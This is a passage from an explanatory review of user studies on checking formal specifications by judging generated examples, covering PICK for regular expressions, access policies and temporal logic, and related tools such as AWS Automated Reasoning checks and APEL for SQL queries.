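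How often either happened depends on the strings that people saw. The any-digits expression accepts 10,000 combinations of month and day. The thirty-day expression rejects 9,642 of these, of which only eight are real dates in any year. If the tool had drawn its strings evenly from the rejected combinations, careful participants would hardly ever have seen the two dates they needed to eliminate the thirty-day expression. Yet about two-thirds of participants eliminated everything. Either the tool drew its strings much less evenly, or mistaken judgments probably produced much of the success.

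The paper doesn't report how often PICK users wrongly eliminated every candidate on the other three problems, where a right candidate was available, though the published study files include the individual responses. Between 16 and 42 per cent of PICK users got those problems wrong in any way, so at most 42 per cent can have eliminated everything on any one of them. On Dates, which had no right candidate, 66 to 70 per cent did. This gap is to be expected, because a user must make at least two mistakes to eliminate a right candidate, while correct answers can eliminate wrong ones. So the absence of a right candidate did make a difference, even if some people reached the right result by mistake.

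People in the control group, who only read the expressions, were not very good at telling whether any candidate was right. 7 of 50 said that none was right for abWords, although one was, and 13 of 50 correctly said that none was right for Dates.

Excluding the disputed Dates problem, the control group averaged 45 per cent, the group with the list 61 per cent, and the group without it 71 per cent, so PICK's advantage doesn't depend on that problem. But abWords is then the only regular-expression problem on which the advantage remains statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and it is the most like a textbook exercise of the four.

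### The access-rule study

An access policy specifies who may do what. In attribute-based access control, this depends on properties of the person, the resource and the action. When PICK is used for such policies, each example is a request, such as a teaching assistant asking to grade a student's submitted assignment, and the user says whether the policy should allow it.

Policies mention groups such as "faculty" rather than individual people, so the number of people and resources has no fixed limit. PICK sets a limit, as other policy analysis tools do. Within that limit, it turns the two policies and the request into one large logical formula. A SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true, can then find a request that one policy allows and the other denies. The prototype took a few seconds for each request, so Prasad and colleagues prepared the requests in advance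 so that participants never had to wait.

The study again had three groups of 50 people, none of whom had taken part in the other PICK studies. It used three problems. Accounting covered who may read and edit financial and legal documents, some of which were archived or under audit. Staff in training could not edit them. Grading covered access to a course gradebook. Technology covered access to firewalls and servers, and only people on call could perform some actions after hours. In every problem, one person could hold two roles.

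For each problem, the researchers wrote a description and had a model turn it into a policy, which they checked and used as the right answer. They then altered this policy to make three wrong candidates: one that allowed more requests, one that allowed fewer, and one that allowed some extra requests and denied some that the right answer allowed.

| Problem | Control | List shown | List hidden | p, shown | p, hidden |
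|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting | 40 | 66 | 70 | .016 | .005 |
| Grading | 46 | 68 | 66 | .043 | .070 |
| Technology | 46 | 60 | 64 | .229 | .108 |

Both PICK groups did significantly better than the control group on Accounting, and the group that saw the list also did so on Grading. These results come from nine tests, again with no mention of a correction for multiple comparisons. A Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to about .0056, and only the Accounting result with the list hidden (p = .0049) would pass.

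The individual results are therefore weaker than the ones for abWords. Both PICK groups still did better than the control group on all three problems, by 14 to 30 percentage points. They had also done better on all four regular-expression problems. With 50 people in each group, a real difference of 14 points will often not be statistically significant. PICK probably helped with access rules, but the study doesn't establish how much it helped on any one problem.

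All three problems included a correct policy, so rejecting every candidate was always a mistake. Only a few people in the control group did so, but people in each PICK group were two to four times as likely to. Prasad and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison and didn't test it for significance. They suggest that the thresholds might need changing, and argue that someone left with no policy is better off than someone who unknowingly chooses a subtly wrong one. An administrator granting access to real files would probably agree. But these participants had rejected a correct policy, and outside an experiment they would have had to go back over their answers or rewrite a request that had nothing wrong with it.

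The policies were kept small so that the control group wouldn't have too much to read. Real policies can cover hundreds of roles. Prasad and colleagues expect PICK's advantage to grow with policy size, because nobody will read several versions of a policy hundreds of lines long, while each request stays short. That seems likely, but the study didn't test it. Older policy analysis tools, such as Margrave for firewalls, could already show requests that two policies treat differently, but as far as Prasad and colleagues know, nobody had run a formal user study on any of them.

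In both studies, participants judged examples against a description that somebody else had written. Prasad and colleagues left out badly worded requests because a request that seems vague to a researcher may not seem vague to a participant. Every problem therefore had a known right answer, so the responses could be scored. But this also means the studies measured how well people can match formal candidates to a clear description. A user of the real tool has to compare each example with what they want, which may be less clear than any of these descriptions.

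### REGAE and FlashProg

REGAE, the closest earlier tool, synthesises regular expressions from strings the user supplies. The user can inspect the expressions it finds, select two, and ask for strings on which they differ. PICK computes the same set differences, but REGAE's users have to know when to ask and which two expressions to compare. PICK makes these choices automatically, and its users never need to look at an expression.

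Zhang, Lowmanstone, Wang and Glassman tested REGAE in 2020 with twelve people. Each person worked both with its support for examples and without it, when they could only inspect and annotate the expressions the synthesiser had found. More of them finished their tasks with the support, and they took less time and felt more confident in the result.

FlashProg, which Mayer and colleagues presented in 2015, helps people extract data from text files. The user marks a few pieces of text to extract, and many programs usually fit those marks. FlashProg can then look for places in the user's file where the programs disagree, and ask the user which result is right. In another mode, users browse the programs directly. In the user studies, people made fewer errors with either mode than with neither, and took about as long.

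These results suggest that judging examples needn't be slow, which the PICK studies couldn't show. But the tasks differed, and REGAE's study was small. Prasad and colleagues decided against a direct comparison with such tools because those tools divide the work between user and machine differently.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

People already judge generated examples in a commercial product, Automated Reasoning checks from Amazon Web Services (AWS), which compares a chatbot's answers with a set of logical rules. A customer uploads a document such as a leave policy. According to AWS, the system then breaks the text into small units, translates them into formal logic and combines them into one model. The feature became generally available in August 2025, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025).

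The translation can go wrong, so the customer needs a way to check the rules. The product's documentation, AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy*, recommends starting with generated scenarios. A scenario is a situation that the current rules allow, and the system first shows the ones most likely to be wrong. If the situation should be possible, the customer gives a thumbs up, and the system saves it as a test for later versions of the rules. If not, they give a thumbs down and explain why in ordinary words.

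In the documentation's example, full-time employees qualify for parental leave after 12 months. A scenario shows a full-time employee with three months of service as eligible. The customer gives it a thumbs down and writes that employees need at least 12 months. The system uses this feedback to propose a rule change, which the customer reviews before accepting.

PICK's users make the same kind of judgment, but AWS uses it differently. AWS generates scenarios from a single set of rules, so the scenarios don't distinguish between candidates, and a thumbs down leads to repairing the rules instead of eliminating a candidate. The customer can fix an error even if the system has never produced a correct version, but has to read the proposed rules, which PICK's users can avoid.

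A missing rule lets impossible situations through, and the customer may see one. But because the scenarios include only what the rules allow, the customer never sees a situation that a rule wrongly excludes. PICK can show a string that one candidate rejects because another candidate accepts it, but here there is no other candidate. The customer might still notice the error from a related scenario, such as one where an employee who should qualify for leave doesn't.

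AWS also has customers write test questions with model answers to check whether the system translates ordinary sentences correctly. The system might, for instance, translate "2 years" of service as 2 months instead of 24. In June 2026, AWS added automated ways to refine a policy with less manual effort, including one for customers who have already written such tests (*Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*, 2026).

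AWS claims that the finished checks detect correct chatbot answers with up to 99 per cent accuracy. That figure doesn't measure how well customers judge scenarios, or how often a customer's thumbs down leads to the right rule.

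## Temporal logic: writing formulas, reading formulas and judging traces

Temporal logic describes how something behaves over time. A formula might specify that whenever somebody calls a lift, it eventually arrives. Engineers use linear temporal logic (LTL) to check hardware and software designs, and roboticists use it to specify robots' tasks. Prasad and colleagues also tested PICK on LTL. Other researchers have measured how well people write LTL formulas, read them and judge traces against them.

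A trace is a sequence of states. In most of the studies below, each state is a panel with a red, a green and a blue light, each on or off. LTL traces never end, so a drawing shows the first few states and an arrow back to the ones that repeat forever.

LTL combines ordinary "and" (`&`), "not" (`!`) and "if … then" (`->`) with four operators:

| Formula | When it holds at a state |
|---|---|
| `G(x)` | x holds in this state and every later one |
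| `F(x)` | x holds in this state or some later one |
| `X(x)` | x holds in the next state |
| `x U y` | y holds now or later, and x holds in every state before that |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at its first state. If `r` means that red is on, the formula `r` by itself says only that red is on in the first state. The operator U, for "until", causes the most trouble, so its exact definition is useful. Let $T_k$ be the trace $T$ without its first $k$ states. Then

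$$T \models x\,U\,y \iff \text{for some } k \ge 0,\; T_k \models y \text{ and } T_j \models x \text{ for every } j < k.$$

If y holds in the first state, then $k = 0$ and x never has to hold at all.

### "Red is on in exactly one state"

Suppose a user wants red to be on in exactly one state, which need not be the first. This formula is correct:

`(!r) U (r & X(G(!r)))`

Red stays off until a state where it is on, and from the next state onwards it is off for ever. A plausible wrong version is shorter:

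`F(r & X(G(!r)))`

The formula accepts a trace in which red is on twice and then off for ever, because F can refer to any state, including the last red one. The formula still sounds right when translated into English as "at some point red is on, and after that it stays off".

Another correct version is `F(r) & G(r -> X(G(!r)))`, which means that red comes on at some point and, whenever it is on, it is off from the next state onwards. If the writer forgets the first G, the second half applies only when red is on in the first state. If red is off in that state, it can come on repeatedly later.

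| Red light | Correct | Short version with F | Version with G missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| off, on, then off for ever | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| on, on, then off for ever | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| off, then on for ever | rejects | rejects | accepts |

To judge these traces, a person only has to count the states in which red is on.

### Writing and reading formulas

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied the mistakes people make with LTL. Two of the researchers had attended a talk on robot planning where the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither he nor the rest of the audience noticed.

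The researchers began with 90 students on a logic course at an American university, who wrote questions for one another and answered them. They turned the most revealing questions into a test, which they gave to 57 students from the next year's course, then to 29 researchers who had seen LTL before, and finally to 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. The three groups got 23, 15 and 24 per cent of answers wrong when describing a formula in English, and 47, 28 and 47 per cent wrong when writing a formula from an English description.

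The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out G, the LTL operator for "always". In English, "if red is on, blue comes on later" usually describes a rule that holds at all times, but in LTL the rule applies only to the first state unless the writer puts a G in front. Mistakes with G, usually a missing one, appeared in 64 answers, and at least one answer to every writing question had such a mistake. Twelve students in the second round, three in the last round and two researchers who specialise in formal methods wrote the short version with F or made the same mistake.

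People also read U as the English word "until". *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "no cookie until homework is done". In English, a child who never does the homework and never gets a cookie has kept the rule, but in LTL the child has broken it, because U requires the homework to be done eventually. Others believe that in "x U y", x must stop holding when y begins, which LTL doesn't require.

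Experts can also forget that $k$ may be 0. *Little Tricky Logic* gives `G(r) U (!r)` as a common wrong answer and calls it unsatisfiable, but by the paper's definition of `U`, any trace that starts with red off satisfies it.

Some mistakes came from the notation. One version of the test used a language that spells X as "after", and some students wrote "after" between two clauses, as they would in English. The language treated the spaces around it as "and", so these formulas produced no error message. After the researchers reported this, the board of Alloy, a related modelling tool, agreed to change that rule.

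In 18 answers from the second round, the students had simply read the English differently from the researchers. Some students required blue to be off first when asked for a formula saying that blue "will turn on", but the researchers had meant only that blue would be on now or later. If the students had judged a single trace with blue on from the start, their answers would have revealed the difference.

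### Judging a trace against a formula

Participants in the test also judged whether a given trace satisfied a given formula. Greenman and colleagues found signs of a misconception in 64 of 513 answers from the second-round students, 4 of 116 from the researchers and 14 of 99 from the students who thought aloud. Almost half of these 82 errors came from forgetting that y must eventually hold in `x U y`.

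Greenman, Prasad and colleagues reported five more sets of results from four groups in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (2024). The table gives the percentage of wrong answers. The first three groups worked mainly with a variant of LTL for traces that end. The fourth group, American students, learned ordinary LTL for a course on embedded systems. They took one test after reading the textbook and a harder one after a lecture.

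| Group | Judging a trace | Describing a formula | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 British students, 2023 | 2 | 16 | 21 |
| 18 British students, 2024 | 3 | 16 | 25 |
| 24 people, mostly from a research symposium | 8 | 20 | 34 |
| 31 American students, before the lecture | 27 | 48 | 66 |
| 24 American students, after the lecture | 20 | 39 | 63 |

The tests differed, so the rows can't be compared with each other. But within every row, judging traces produced the fewest errors and writing formulas produced the most.

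Students judged traces more accurately than they described formulas partly because of guessing. A trace question has two possible answers, so a guess is right half the time, but students are unlikely to guess a correct description. If all the wrong answers about traces came from guesses, the American students guessed on about 54 per cent of those questions before the lecture and 40 per cent after it, which is close to their error rates for describing formulas. Beginners may therefore find judging a trace against a formula about as hard as reading the formula.

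PICK's users have an easier task because they compare the trace with an English description or with what they have in mind. They don't need to know that U requires y to hold eventually. They can still misread the English or overlook a state.

### Checking that a specification guarantees the right behaviour

Someone who approves a specification needs to know what it means and whether everything it allows is acceptable. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can judge this in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*. STL stands for signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that adds quantities and time limits. For example, `G[470,491](z < 1.69)` means that z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491.

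Siu and colleagues showed 62 people a game of capture the flag on a grid, with a specification for the blue team's moves. Blue had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never moved. If $P$ is the set of plans that satisfy the specification and $W$ the set of plans that win, the specification is valid when $P$ isn't empty and

$$P \subseteq W.$$

Participants could answer that the specification was valid, that it allowed blue to lose, or that no plan could satisfy it. Each person judged 30 cases and got 45 per cent right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the cases in the pool were valid, so a person who always answered "valid" could expect to get 50 per cent right.

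The format of the specification made no significant difference. Participants saw some as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees, and tended to prefer the English. People who knew more about formal methods did somewhat better, but the 13 who were familiar with the field were as confident when wrong as when right.

People were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. But a winning plan shows only that $P$ and $W$ overlap. To show that a specification is invalid, a person has to find a plan that satisfies it and loses.

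Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers, published between 2012 and 2022, that claimed people could interpret temporal-logic specifications. No paper had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to help people in a follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*. They borrowed active learning from education research, where it means that students learn by doing something with the material. Their 55 participants judged ten specifications each in a similar game, and the specifications were longer than in the first study. There were three conditions:

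- **Control:** participants judged each specification as valid or invalid without having to produce any examples.
- **Active learning:** before answering "valid", participants had to draw three routes that satisfied the specification and won. Before answering "invalid", they had to draw one that satisfied it and lost.
- **Active learning with feedback:** participants drew the same routes, and a program checked that each one satisfied the specification. After three failed attempts they could give up and guess, but the researchers counted the guess as wrong.

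Overall accuracy was 65 per cent, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the three conditions didn't differ significantly. A person guessing between two answers would get 50 per cent. (The 45 per cent in the earlier study isn't directly comparable, because those participants had three options.)

The design may have hidden some benefit of feedback, because a participant who gave up and guessed correctly got no credit. The exercise also had a logical weakness. An invalid specification can easily allow three winning routes, so a participant could do everything required before answering "valid" without ever looking at a losing route.

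PICK users don't have to find such routes, because the program chooses the examples. After their own study, Siu and colleagues had similarly proposed showing people several specifications and asking which is valid, and showing example behaviours alongside a specification. They also expected that, in practice, people would check a set of rules rather than judge one trace after another. But when a program chooses the traces, a user may need to judge only a few.

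### PICK's temporal-logic study

Prasad and colleagues gave PICK to 50 people recruited online. Participants had programming experience and knew some Boolean logic, but the researchers didn't assume that they knew LTL. They did a few practice judgments with feedback, then judged traces for three problems without seeing any formulas:

- **RedOnce:** red is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first. There were nine candidates.
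- **RedOnOff:** red is on for zero or more states, then turns off and stays off. There were seven candidates.
- **RedBlue:** whenever red is on, blue is on then or at some later point. There were three candidates.

The candidates came from the two Greenman studies, not from a model. Each set included a correct formula and wrong ones written by people with some knowledge of LTL. Prasad and colleagues argue that a model trained on human writing might make the same mistakes.

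PICK's users chose the right formula in 84 of 150 cases (56.0 per cent). In the earlier studies, people who wrote formulas for the same problems got 104 of 240 right (43.3 per cent) in the first and 59 of 134 right (44.0 per cent) in the second. People who reached the right formula with PICK made a median of 14 judgments for RedOnce, 16 for RedOnOff and 8 for RedBlue.

PICK's users did significantly better than both comparison groups on RedOnce, but the differences on the other two problems weren't significant. A non-significant difference doesn't show that two groups are equally good, so Prasad and colleagues also used a non-inferiority test, which asks whether one group is at most slightly worse than another. They set the limit at 10 percentage points. If $p_N$ is the novices' accuracy and $p_T$ that of the people with training, the test tries to reject the hypothesis

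$$p_N - p_T \le -0.10.$$

For example, the novices' overall lead over the first comparison group was 12.7 points. A simple calculation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3 to 23 points. The whole interval is above −10, so the novices pass. They also pass against the second group, where the interval runs from just above 0 to about 24 points. These calculations treat the novices' 150 answers as independent, but each novice gave three, so the true uncertainty may be larger.

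On individual problems, novices passed the non-inferiority test against both groups on RedOnce and against the first group on RedOnOff. The other three tests were inconclusive, including both for RedBlue. One of the ordinary comparisons on RedBlue had a p-value of .07. If the novices had led by enough to produce that value, they would easily have passed the non-inferiority test. So the people with training must have done better in that comparison, and the novices' overall lead comes largely from RedOnce.

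The two problems differ in ways that could explain this. The RedOnce formula is hard to write, but its traces are easy to judge by counting. The RedBlue formula is short, `G(r -> F(b))`, but its traces are harder to judge because the user has to notice that blue is missing. Both wrong candidates for RedBlue accept every trace that the correct one accepts, and some others, so the user should reject every trace that distinguishes the three. A tendency to approve traces would therefore do particular harm on RedBlue. Siu and colleagues found that people tend to approve specifications, and they saw signs of the same tendency when they reanalysed the trace judgments from *Little Tricky Logic*.

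### What the comparison leaves out

The biggest problem with the comparison is that PICK's users chose from a set that contained the right formula, while the others had to write one from scratch. Choosing at random would have given the right formula about 20 per cent of the time, averaged over the three problems. The novices did much better than that, so their judgments clearly carried information. But people who know LTL might also do better with a list to choose from. Unlike the studies of regular expressions and access rules, this one had no control group choosing from the same candidates, so it can't separate the benefit of judging traces from the benefit of being given the right formula.

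Nor were the comparison groups especially expert. Students wrote 340 of the 398 formulas in *Little Tricky Logic*. The 134 answers from the 2024 study probably came from the American students, because the first test had two writing questions for 31 people and the second included all three problems for 24, and

$$31 \times 2 + 24 \times 3 = 134.$$

Their accuracy is also consistent with this, since the other groups in that study got far more than 44 per cent of their formulas right. If this is right, 62 of the answers came from students who hadn't yet had a lecture on LTL.

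Whether a novice with a model and PICK could do as well as someone who has studied a little LTL depends on coverage, the share of requests for which the model's candidates include the right formula. If novices choose correctly in 56 per cent of those cases, they would need coverage of about 77 per cent to match the first comparison group's 43.3 per cent. The study doesn't show whether a model would reach that level, because the researchers supplied the candidates themselves.

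### LtlTalk and nl2spec

In LtlTalk (Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar, 2020), the user gives a command in ordinary language and demonstrates the behaviour. One demonstration usually fits many formulas. For example, a demonstration in which red is off, then on, then off for ever satisfies all three formulas in the table near the start of this section. LtlTalk uses the command's wording to narrow down the formulas, then generates new situations and asks the user about them. Prasad and colleagues group it with tools that leave users to invent examples, but that applies mainly to the demonstration, after which the user judges cases much as in PICK.

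The demonstration gives the system a behaviour that the user definitely wants, before any candidate has influenced the user. But the user has to be able to produce a demonstration, which may be easy for a robot on a grid and much harder for a computer network.

In nl2spec (Cosler and colleagues, 2023), a language model translates parts of the user's request into small formulas and shows which words each one came from. The user can correct these translations, and the model uses the corrections to produce a new formula for the whole request. A user can therefore reach a formula that the model didn't offer at first, which PICK's users can do only by rewriting the request or adding examples.

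However, nl2spec's users have to read LTL. Short formulas are easier to read than long ones, but a mistake can also lie in how they are combined. In the short version of RedOnce, a user could correctly approve `r` for "red is on" and `X(G(!r))` for "off from then on" and still miss the mistake, which is in the F that joins them. Two formal-methods researchers made this mistake. Someone who has never seen LTL could catch it by rejecting a trace with two red states.

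## Database queries: choosing the right answer on a small database

A regular expression accepts or rejects a string, and a temporal formula does the same with a trace. A database query instead returns an answer, such as a number or a list of names, that depends on the database's contents. To judge a query by example, a person has to see some data and say which answer is right for it.

*Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) describes APEL, a system for users who can't read SQL. They see a request in English, a tiny database and up to six possible answers, and they choose one answer or say that none is right. The candidate queries come from Codex, OpenAI's 2021 model. Zhong and colleagues wanted a cheap way to produce training data, so their users are annotators who work through other people's requests.

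### Two students called Alice

One request reads "Find the first name of students who have both cat and dog pets." A candidate might look like this, in a simplified form:

```
SELECT first_name FROM students JOIN pets ON id = owner_id WHERE type = 'cat'
INTERSECT
SELECT first_name FROM students JOIN pets ON id = owner_id WHERE type = 'dog'
```

`JOIN` matches each pet with its owner, and `INTERSECT` keeps whatever appears in both lists. The query reads almost like the request, and Zhong and colleagues think that even experts would struggle to see what is wrong with it. Now run it on this database:

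| Student | Pet |
|---|---|
| Alice Jones | dog |
| Alice Smith | cat |

The query returns "Alice", although neither Alice owns both kinds of pet, because it compares first names. A correct query would find the students in both lists by their identity numbers and then look up their names. An annotator can see that the answer should be empty without knowing why the query is wrong.

The two queries give different answers only when two students share a first name. Someone making up their own test data would probably give every student a different name, so they would never see the error.

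### Updating the candidates after an answer

PICK counts votes against each candidate, while APEL gives each candidate a probability and updates it after every answer. To set the starting probabilities, Zhong and colleagues collected 4,000 queries from Codex for each request, discarded those that wouldn't run, and merged those that returned the same results on 1,000 random databases. They kept the 16 largest groups and used each group's share of the queries as its starting probability.

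After question $t$, Bayes' theorem gives the new probability of a candidate $s$:

$$p_t(s) = \frac{p_{t-1}(s)\,\ell_t(s)}{\sum_{c} p_{t-1}(c)\,\ell_t(c)}$$

Here $p_{t-1}(s)$ is the candidate's probability before the question, and $p_0(s)$ is its starting probability. The term $\ell_t(s)$ is the chance that this annotator would give this response if the candidate's output on the database were correct. The sum in the denominator runs over all candidates $c$ and makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

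Suppose three candidate queries have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. On a small database, the first returns 19 and the other two return 23. An annotator who is right 90 per cent of the time picks 23.

| Candidate | Before | Output | Chance of picking 23 if this output is right | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 19 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Second | 0.3 | 23 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
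| Third | 0.2 | 23 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

The products add up to 0.50, and dividing each by 0.50 gives the last column. The candidate the model first rated most likely is now the least likely, but if a second, equally reliable annotator picks 19 on the same database, the probabilities return to exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The second candidate stays one and a half times as likely as the third throughout, because both give the same answer on this database.

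The method needs an estimate of how often people are wrong. During their human study, Zhong and colleagues assumed that an annotator would answer correctly with probability 0.7 and otherwise choose at random. Afterwards they estimated error rates for each annotator and each subject area, without using the correct answers. They treated annotators who often agreed with the others and with Codex as more reliable. This is sensible on average, but it penalises an annotator who notices something everyone else has missed.

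### Choosing the next database

Before each question, APEL looks for a database on which the answer should remove as much uncertainty as possible. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

$$H(p) = -\sum_s p(s)\log_2 p(s)$$

Entropy is zero when one candidate is certain, and $\log_2 n$ bits when $n$ candidates are equally likely. The expected information gain of a database $i$ is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer:

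$$\mathrm{IG}(i) = H(p_{t-1}) - \sum_r p_{t-1}(r)\, H(p_t^{\,r})$$

The sum runs over the possible responses $r$. $p_{t-1}(r)$ is the probability of response $r$, given the annotator's error rate and the candidates' current probabilities, and $p_t^{\,r}$ is the distribution over candidates after that response.

In the example, the entropy starts at 1.49 bits. It falls to 1.34 bits if the annotator picks 23 and to 0.57 bits if they pick 19. The two responses are equally likely, so the expected gain is 0.53 bits. With a database on which all three candidates gave different outputs, the expected gain would be 0.94 bits, assuming the annotator was still right 90 per cent of the time and otherwise equally likely to pick either wrong output.

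The same reasoning gives a lower limit on the number of questions. A series of $k$ yes-or-no answers can turn out in $2^k$ ways, so even perfect answers can't be sure of separating $n$ candidates unless

$$k \ge \lceil \log_2 n \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Four candidates need two answers, and ten or sixteen need four. Reaching this limit requires questions that divide the remaining candidates about evenly. A choice among six outputs can convey more than a yes or no, so two such questions could in principle separate sixteen candidates. Mistakes push all these numbers up.

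Prasad and colleagues chose not to maximise information gain in PICK. They argue that people misjudge examples and have elastic intentions, so a mathematically optimal question may be little more useful in practice than a good one. Zhong and colleagues did find that better questions helped in a side experiment on regular expressions. GPT-4 supplied ten candidates for each request. The right one was the model's first choice in 64 per cent of cases and among the ten in 77 per cent. With a simulated user and at most three questions, APEL's method reached the full 77 per cent, while a simpler method reached 68. The simpler method asked only about strings that the leading candidate accepts, whereas PICK looks for disagreement among the candidates, so the experiment doesn't show that PICK would gain from better questions.

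### Cutting a large database down to a few records

For regular expressions, a computer can derive a distinguishing string directly from two candidates. No general method does this for SQL, so APEL searches by trial and error:

1. It generates many large random databases that follow the structure of the real one, and keeps the one with the highest expected information gain.
2. It deletes a random 5 per cent of the records. If the gain falls, it tries other deletions, up to 20 in all, and keeps the best.
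3. It repeats the deletions many times and picks the most informative database it has seen with no more than 30 records.
4. It runs the whole search three times, keeps the best result, and removes tables and columns that no candidate mentions.

When two databases are equally informative, Zhong and colleagues choose the smaller one, using the number of records as a rough measure of the annotator's effort.

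In the simulated test, the user always chose the output of the expert-written query in Spider, a standard collection of requests paired with SQL. Codex's first choice was right for 72 per cent of the requests. With up to three questions, APEL raised this to 91 per cent, close to its coverage of 94 per cent. On the hardest requests, it raised accuracy from 45 to 75 per cent, with coverage of 81 per cent. The simulated user made no mistakes, so the gaps between accuracy and coverage come from the three-question limit and from cases where the search failed to find a database that distinguished the candidate queries.

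Zhong and colleagues also tried asking one question on Spider's own sample databases. This gave 86 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for APEL after one question on a small database. The larger databases are therefore better when a program answers the question. But they held 33,295 records on average, too many for a person to work out an answer by eye, while APEL's held about ten across all the questions on a request.

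Even a small database can confuse people if its values look random, or distract them if it puts the United States in Asia. APEL therefore copies its values from the sample database and starts from that database's records where it can. It also keeps names unique if they are unique in the sample, unless it needs duplicates, such as the two Alices, to find an informative database. Annotators learn from the training video that different people can share a name.

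Very small databases cause another problem. If a request asks for the youngest person in section A and section A is empty, the answer is undefined. If section A has only one person, "youngest" makes no difference. APEL avoids such cases by adding decoys to the candidate queries. One decoy always returns nothing, and the others are copies of the real candidates with an operation such as "minimum" removed. Because APEL searches for databases on which the candidates disagree, it then tends to choose ones where the real candidates return different results from the decoys.

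Finding one database can take several minutes, so Zhong and colleagues computed the questions for their human study in advance, using about 100 hours of processor time for 240 requests. PICK stops searching after about a second.

### Eleven people who didn't know SQL

The human study used 240 requests from Spider. The annotators were 11 university students who had never used SQL and weren't studying computer science. They watched a 12-minute video and then chose outputs, with a limit of four minutes per question. On average, 2.5 people worked on each request, and each answered 1.84 questions about it. The databases had about eight records on average.

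The table gives the percentage of queries that were right, by Spider's own grades of difficulty.

| Difficulty | Codex's first choice | APEL | Spider's experts | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78 | 83 | 93 | 91 |
| Medium | 65 | 80 | 78 | 91 |
| Hard | 43 | 73 | 63 | 92 |
| Extra hard | 36 | 47 | 50 | 69 |
| All | 59 | 75 | 75 | 88 |

APEL helped most with medium and hard requests. Codex already did fairly well on the easy ones, and the extra hard ones seem to have been too difficult for both the annotators and Codex.

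The 75 per cent accuracy depends on combining several people's answers. When Zhong and colleagues used one randomly chosen annotator per request and eliminated every candidate that conflicted with that person's answers, accuracy was 67 per cent, which is 8 points above Codex instead of 16. The lower figure is probably the better guide for someone who types a request and answers the questions alone, though that person, unlike an annotator, would know what they had meant.

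The tie with the experts is less impressive than it looks. Two members of the research team set the reference answers by going through all 240 requests in APEL themselves. Where their agreed answer differed from the output of Spider's query, they corrected the query if they thought their answer was strictly better. They corrected 61 queries, and the experts' score of 75 per cent is the share of the experts' queries that they left unchanged (179 out of 240).

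As precautions, Zhong and colleagues kept Spider's version whenever a request was ambiguous, wrote down a reason for each correction, and got the endorsement of Spider's corresponding author. But they looked for errors with APEL, the tool they were evaluating, so any mistake that its databases didn't expose would have stayed in the reference answers.

Some of the corrections also change Spider's conventions. For "Who is the youngest person?", Spider's query sorts people by age and returns the first, so it leaves out anyone else who ties for youngest. Spider's annotators favoured short, plausible queries because models at the time could do little with longer ones. Codex was given other Spider queries as examples, so it may have copied these conventions and scored lower as a result. Part of the 16-point gain over Codex may therefore come from the change in conventions.

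Other corrections fix plain errors. One query was meant to count each singer's concerts but left out singers who had given none. Another counted only countries whose form of government was exactly "Republic", so it missed every "Federal Republic". Both errors are easier to notice in a table with three rows than in the SQL.

### Questions that people got wrong

The annotators chose the right output 72 per cent of the time. Zhong and colleagues describe the kinds of mistakes without counting them.

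Arithmetic was one cause, since some questions required people to add 170,115 and 50,456, or to average eight nine-digit numbers. The video told them to use a calculator, but several hard sums in a row are tiring, and some annotators said they wouldn't want to do the task again. The number of records is a poor measure of effort here, because a table with eight rows can be easy to search but tedious to average.

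This problem seems partly avoidable. A database with just two people, one aged 10 and the other 20, is enough to tell an average from a maximum. APEL produces awkward sums because it copies real values to make its tables look natural. Zhong and colleagues suggest estimating how hard each calculation would be for a person and penalizing long additions in the search.

Ambiguous requests were another cause. "Count the number of friends Kyle has" has no clear answer if the table contains two students called Kyle, and "houses or apartments with more than 1 room" may or may not include houses with one room. Some annotators spent a long time guessing what the writer of a request had meant, when the writer could often have answered at once.

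Annotators also had trouble with data that couldn't be true. Sorting people by date of birth should give the same order as sorting them by age from oldest to youngest, but a database may not enforce this. APEL found databases on which the two orders differed and asked annotators which was right. This question distinguishes the candidate queries perfectly, but the two orders would never differ in real data.

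### Why PICK leaves out SQL

One of the two reasons Prasad and colleagues give for not extending PICK to SQL is that no algorithm can always decide whether one query's results will always be contained in another's. PICK therefore couldn't reliably recognise equivalent candidates or find every difference. They accept that an approximation could be good enough, and APEL uses one when it compares queries on 1,000 random databases. APEL may merge two queries whose results differ only on very unusual data, but that risk is small compared with accepting the model's first answer unchecked.

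Their second reason is that a query has meaning only in relation to a database. A person can judge 31-04-2024 on its own, but to judge a query's output they have to work out from the tables what it should have been. This is harder when the output is large. Prasad and colleagues cite the annotators' trouble with sums as evidence that the difficulty remains even with small databases.

They overstate this a little. They describe APEL as working with a fixed database, though it makes a new one for each question, and Zhong and colleagues say that most questions were straightforward. But annotators got more than a quarter of their choices wrong on databases of about eight records. For SQL, generating an informative example isn't enough, because someone still has to calculate the answer.

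### Interactive systems from 2025 and 2026

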